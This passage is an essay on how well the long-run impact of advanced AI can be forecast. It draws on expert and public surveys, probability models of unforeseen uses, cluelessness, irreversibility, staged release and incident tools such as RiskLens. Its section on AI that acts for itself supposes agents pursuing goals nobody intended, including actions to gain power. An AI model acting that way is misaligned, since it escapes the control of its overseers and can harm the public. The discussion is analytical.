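Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but few were sure. The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. Among the optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

Experts were also cautious a decade earlier. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question about machines far more capable than people (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). On average, respondents gave a good outcome a 52% chance. The average was 60% among the most-cited AI researchers and 41% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

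Other surveys cover a fixed period. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* covers the effect on the United States over 20 years, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on the institute's monthly panel survey. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the public about "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the newest figures, for the effect on the United States over 10 years.

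| Who answered | When | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Pew Research Center) | Late 2024 | 56% | 15% |
| Experts on the monthly panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 57.5% | – |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | 69.8% | – |
| Members of the public on the same panel | April–May 2026 | 42.0% | – |
| US adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026 | 16% | 40% |
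| US adults (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July 2026 | 18% | 39% |

The panel's public members are more than twice as hopeful as Americans in general, probably because most had volunteered for earlier research and take more interest in such questions. The makeup of an expert sample also affects its results. In the Pew survey, 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts expected a positive effect. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%.

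People who use AI more tend to be more optimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected a positive effect and 29% a negative one, while 9% of non-users expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. This may be because people who like AI use it more. Of 13 areas of life, Americans expected AI to do more good than harm only in medical research. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

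Much also depends on what people count as a benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI improves rapidly, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if it improves slowly. Experts also expect rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate. Yet they expect the world's average life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Someone who counts only life satisfaction would see almost no benefit.

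All these figures are uncertain, because answers can change greatly with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues got a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if they gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million if they filled in "1 in X".

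Self-selected groups can be even further from the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for AI researchers asked a similar question.

### The argument from missed uses

The case for lowering confidence has three premises and a conclusion:

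1. Forecasters are bad at predicting which uses of a new technology will matter most.
2. A technology's net impact depends mainly on its uses.
3. Advanced AI will have more uses than earlier technologies had.
4. So nobody should be confident now that its net impact will be good, or that it will be bad.

The eight cases support the first premise more strongly for technologies that anyone can use, such as the telephone, than for those whose uses a few organisations choose, such as nuclear reactors. Advanced AI will probably be both kinds, because a teenager can ask it for advice and a government can use it to design weapons.

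The second premise is nearly true by definition, though some downsides hardly depend on how the technology is used. A data centre needs about the same electricity whether people use it to help find a drug or to write spam.

The third premise is plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. But more uses don't necessarily make it harder to predict whether the total effect will be positive, because surprises can cancel out. Suppose each use has an expected effect of +0.5 and a standard deviation (how far results typically stray from the expected value) of 4. With 16 independent uses, the expected total is +8 and its standard deviation is 16, so the chance of a positive total is 69%. With 400 uses, the expected total is +200 and its standard deviation is only 80, so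 the chance rises to 99%.

This reassurance depends more on the surprises having separate causes than on the number of uses. If the effects of any two of the 400 uses have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a positive total falls back to about 65%. Common causes seem likely for AI, because many products run on the same few models and depend on the same courts, schools and regulators to adapt. A flaw in one widely used model, or a government that is slow to respond, would affect hundreds of uses.

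### Putting numbers on it

Suppose an analyst adds up every foreseen effect of advanced AI and gets +10 in some unit of welfare, with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the total has a 98% chance of being above zero. The analyst then adds the unforeseen uses and, with no idea whether they will help or harm, gives them an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 20²), or about 20.6, and the chance of a positive total falls to about 69%.

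| Standard deviation of the unforeseen uses | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 40 | 60% |

The record can't be used to pick the right row, but it helps rule out the first. Recorded music came to matter far more than dictation, the use Edison put first, which suggests that the standard deviation of unforeseen uses is large. Drugs made in bacteria were both foreseen and important, which suggests a smaller one. To stay 90% sure, an analyst has to believe that this standard deviation is no more than about 6, barely above that of the known effects. The histories of the phonograph, the telephone and the chatbot make that hard to defend.

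The average of 0 is also an assumption. People tend to keep using what helps them, so unforeseen uses might do more good than harm. But harms to people who never chose the product, such as the targets of nudify apps, are easy to overlook. An average of +5 would raise the chance of a positive total to 77%, and an average of −5 would lower it to 60%.

By this reckoning, the record should greatly lower the confidence of someone who is 98% sure and barely change that of someone who is 65% sure. Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed already hedged, so the argument applies most strongly to people who have no doubt that AI will save the world or ruin it. The adjustment also leaves the expected total at +10, so an analyst who cares only about the average outcome would make the same decision as before, but with less confidence.

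### A catastrophe could outweigh everything else

Bell curves leave out rare disasters. If the same example also includes a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, the expected total becomes 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −40, even though the total still has about a 65% chance of being positive. Any chance of catastrophe above about 1% makes the expected total negative. Someone who believes the risk is that high can ignore the list of unforeseen uses, because none of them is likely to be large enough to matter.

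The objection's arithmetic is sound, and it shows that something can be probably good without being good on average. But the objection depends on two numbers that nobody can check. A 5% chance of a windfall worth +1,000 would cancel the catastrophe, and 64% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave both extremes some chance.

On the panel's figures, the expected harms and benefits of rapid AI progress can be close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly and 10% if it improves rapidly. Ten per cent of today's population is about 830 million people, so the extra 8 points amount to at least 66 million expected deaths. Experts also thought rapid progress would prevent about 1.15 million deaths from tuberculosis,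 HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. If it prevented that many every year for 50 years, the total would be about 58 million.

Longer lives would tip the balance towards rapid progress, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would tip it against, especially for someone who counts future generations. Adding medians from separate questions is crude, and a modest change to any of these forecasts would change whether the total is positive or negative.

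Past technologies provide little evidence about the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. Forecasters overestimated the danger of most recombinant DNA experiments and how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which is a reason to discount alarming estimates somewhat. However, if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case is no evidence that the risk is small.

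### AI that acts for itself

In all eight cases, people chose how the technology was used. An AI agent, which plans and acts with little supervision, may in effect choose some of its uses itself. Someone who expects such agents to pursue goals that nobody intended can predict a bad outcome without predicting any particular use, just as a spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. If that is right, the second premise fails, because the net impact would depend on what the systems pursue rather than on what people do with them.

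An advanced AI system may carry out a request to the letter and still produce a result that nobody wanted. AI researchers take this idea seriously but disagree about it. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for it, and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents also rated how likely it is that some leading AI systems will have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent thought only one trait, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

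The closest precedent for advanced AI is the engineered bacterium, which can multiply and spread without anyone deciding that it should. Biologists overestimated that danger for most of their experiments, but one precedent proves little, and bacteria can't plan, as advanced AI might. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes a stricter way to use precedents. At least five experts each list as many similar cases as they can and rate how closely each one matches the new situation. An organiser then applies a rule fixed in advance to produce a forecast, for example by adopting the outcome of the closest match. The rule stops people from picking the precedent that suits their conclusion.

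If experts rated every precedent a poor match, the record of past tools would no longer be a reason to doubt forecasts about AI agents, though it would not be a reason to trust them either. Confidence in the forecasts would depend on arguments like Russell's, which nobody has yet been able to test on systems more capable than people.

### Forecasts that did well

Some forecasts have succeeded, such as the median forecasts of AI benchmarks for 2025, and these successes are evidence against the claim that the future is simply unknowable. But most of them were about what a device would do or when it would exist, while the argument from missed uses is about what people do with a device afterwards.

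Skill at forecasting AI benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting long-range risks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the people who forecast those benchmarks gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their accuracy on the benchmarks is not evidence for or against that view. Similarly, short-range accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament was almost unrelated to opinions about long-range risks.

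Forecasts of AI capabilities also still tend to be too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The groups' median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

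### When ignorance cancels out

If nobody knows whether a product will do harm, that ignorance supports neither a company that wants to go ahead nor a critic who wants it to stop. AI researchers are similarly divided. When asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

Philosophers call the general problem of not knowing the long-run effects of our acts cluelessness. James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nearly every act has effects that spread for centuries, and the ones we can see may be a tiny part of the total. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we can hardly ever know whether we have acted rightly.

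The usual reply is that the invisible effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor, so he could ignore both possibilities and act on what he could see. Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts this reply for such cases, which she calls simple cluelessness. She thinks it fails in cases of complex cluelessness, where we have definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Her example is giving to a charity that saves children's lives. The gift may also change the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good.

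Advanced AI fits her second description. There are specific reasons to expect both cures and new weapons, so we would need more knowledge than anybody has to set the average of the unforeseen effects at 0. If any average from −15 to +15 is reasonable, the chance of a positive total in the worked example lies anywhere from 40% to 89%, and no single figure in that range is right.

Some philosophers argue that a careful person should still settle on a best guess within the range of reasonable estimates, since every decision implies one. Others would allow any choice that some reasonable estimate supports, which might permit either rushing ahead with AI or banning it. It is more useful to look for choices that would turn out tolerably across the whole range.

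### Choices that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a way to break the tie in 1974, while studying whether to develop wild land, which is hard to restore. They showed that when a choice is irreversible and better information is on the way, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose an AI product has an even chance of being worth +30 or −20 to society, and nobody can undo its release. Releasing it today has an expected value of +5. If a year of study would reveal which it is, the developer could wait and release it only if it is good, for an expected value of +15. Waiting is worth 10 more, minus any loss from the delay. But if the developer could withdraw a bad product after a year with a loss of only 2, releasing it now would be worth +14, and immediate release would be better if the delay lost more than 1.

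The case for waiting to release a model depends on whether the release would be hard to undo, which a developer can check without forecasting how people will use the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one after thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Three things weaken the case for delay. Studying a product before release may teach little if people discover its uses only by using it, as they did with ChatGPT. A company that waits preserves society's choice only if its rivals wait too. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a cure arrives. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever path closes off fewer options, and for medical uses of AI that may well be the faster one.

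David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can see what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Facebook could easily have dropped its ranked feed in 2006, when there was no evidence about its effects, but a multibillion-dollar advertising business now depends on it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives alive. Late change is sometimes possible. Governments restricted CFCs long after industry had come to rely on them, though it helped that chemical companies could make substitutes.

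Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, drew a similar lesson for military planners in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). Planners will always want more foresight than they can have, and preparing for a range of scenarios helps but doesn't stop them from being wrong. Danzig therefore advised them to assume that some predictions will fail, and so to delay decisions that can wait, shorten the time between a decision and its result, buy equipment that can serve several purposes, build for the short term and keep rival approaches going. For AI, that would favour rules with expiry dates over permanent ones, and several safety methods over one. However, duplicates and short-lived equipment are expensive, and companies can't easily invest under rules that may change every two years.

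### Releasing in stages, recording incidents and imagining harms

Staged release, which OpenAI tried with GPT-2, lets a developer watch real people use a product while it can still be changed. It is better suited to finding unforeseen uses than laboratory study, but it can miss rare or slow harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance, and would then have to recognise that the product caused the harm. Emotional dependence that takes a year to develop would not appear in a three-month trial of any size.

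Governments may also require AI systems to be released in stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two already released Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

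Incident monitoring begins after staged release ends. The AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC record failures and controversies. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) drew 346 AIAAIC incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the 20 months after that. Some of the rise probably reflects more thorough collection, and nobody can turn such counts into a rate without knowing how much people used AI in each period. The databases also favour dramatic events that journalists can report. They miss gradual harms, such as a pupil learning a little less each term because a chatbot does the homework, as well as unexpected benefits, so incident counts can't measure net impact.

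Tools for anticipating harms are meant to be used even earlier. Besides Farsight, they include AHA!, which uses a language model to invent examples of how a system might hurt different people; BLIP, which extracts the side effects of digital products from news articles; and ExploreGen, which lists possible uses and classifies them by the risk levels in EU law.

RiskLens, the tool built by Tang and colleagues, describes a new product by eight features, such as its users, its setting and the kind of output it produces. It then ranks past incidents by how many of these features they share with the product and how similar the written descriptions are. A developer planning a medical chatbot would see the five closest incidents, each with a short scenario of how it might happen again.

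An AI judge preferred RiskLens's choice of incidents to that of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products that appeared later. After 21 people tried the tool, Tang and colleagues added 13 features that these users thought were missing, such as which vulnerable groups a product affects, and the rate rose to 91.4%. But an AI model also wrote the relevance ratings that trained the tool, so the scores mainly measure agreement between AI systems, although a sample was checked against human opinions. A tool that works from precedents will also do best with harms that have already happened somewhere, so people could have used it to foresee dependence on a new companion app in 2025 but not on the first such app.

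Developers can use all three kinds of response together, and each covers part of what the others miss. Anticipation tools take few resources and a team can use them before it builds anything, but they produce false alarms. Staged release gives better evidence but causes delay. Databases reveal harms that both have missed, but only after someone has suffered them.

Researchers could test the anticipation tools by giving each one only the incidents recorded up to a certain date, asking it to list the harms of products launched soon afterwards, and counting how many occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tests people in a similar way by inviting anyone to record predictions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion before the results are known. Its questions do not cover which new uses will matter most, the kind of forecast that has failed most often.
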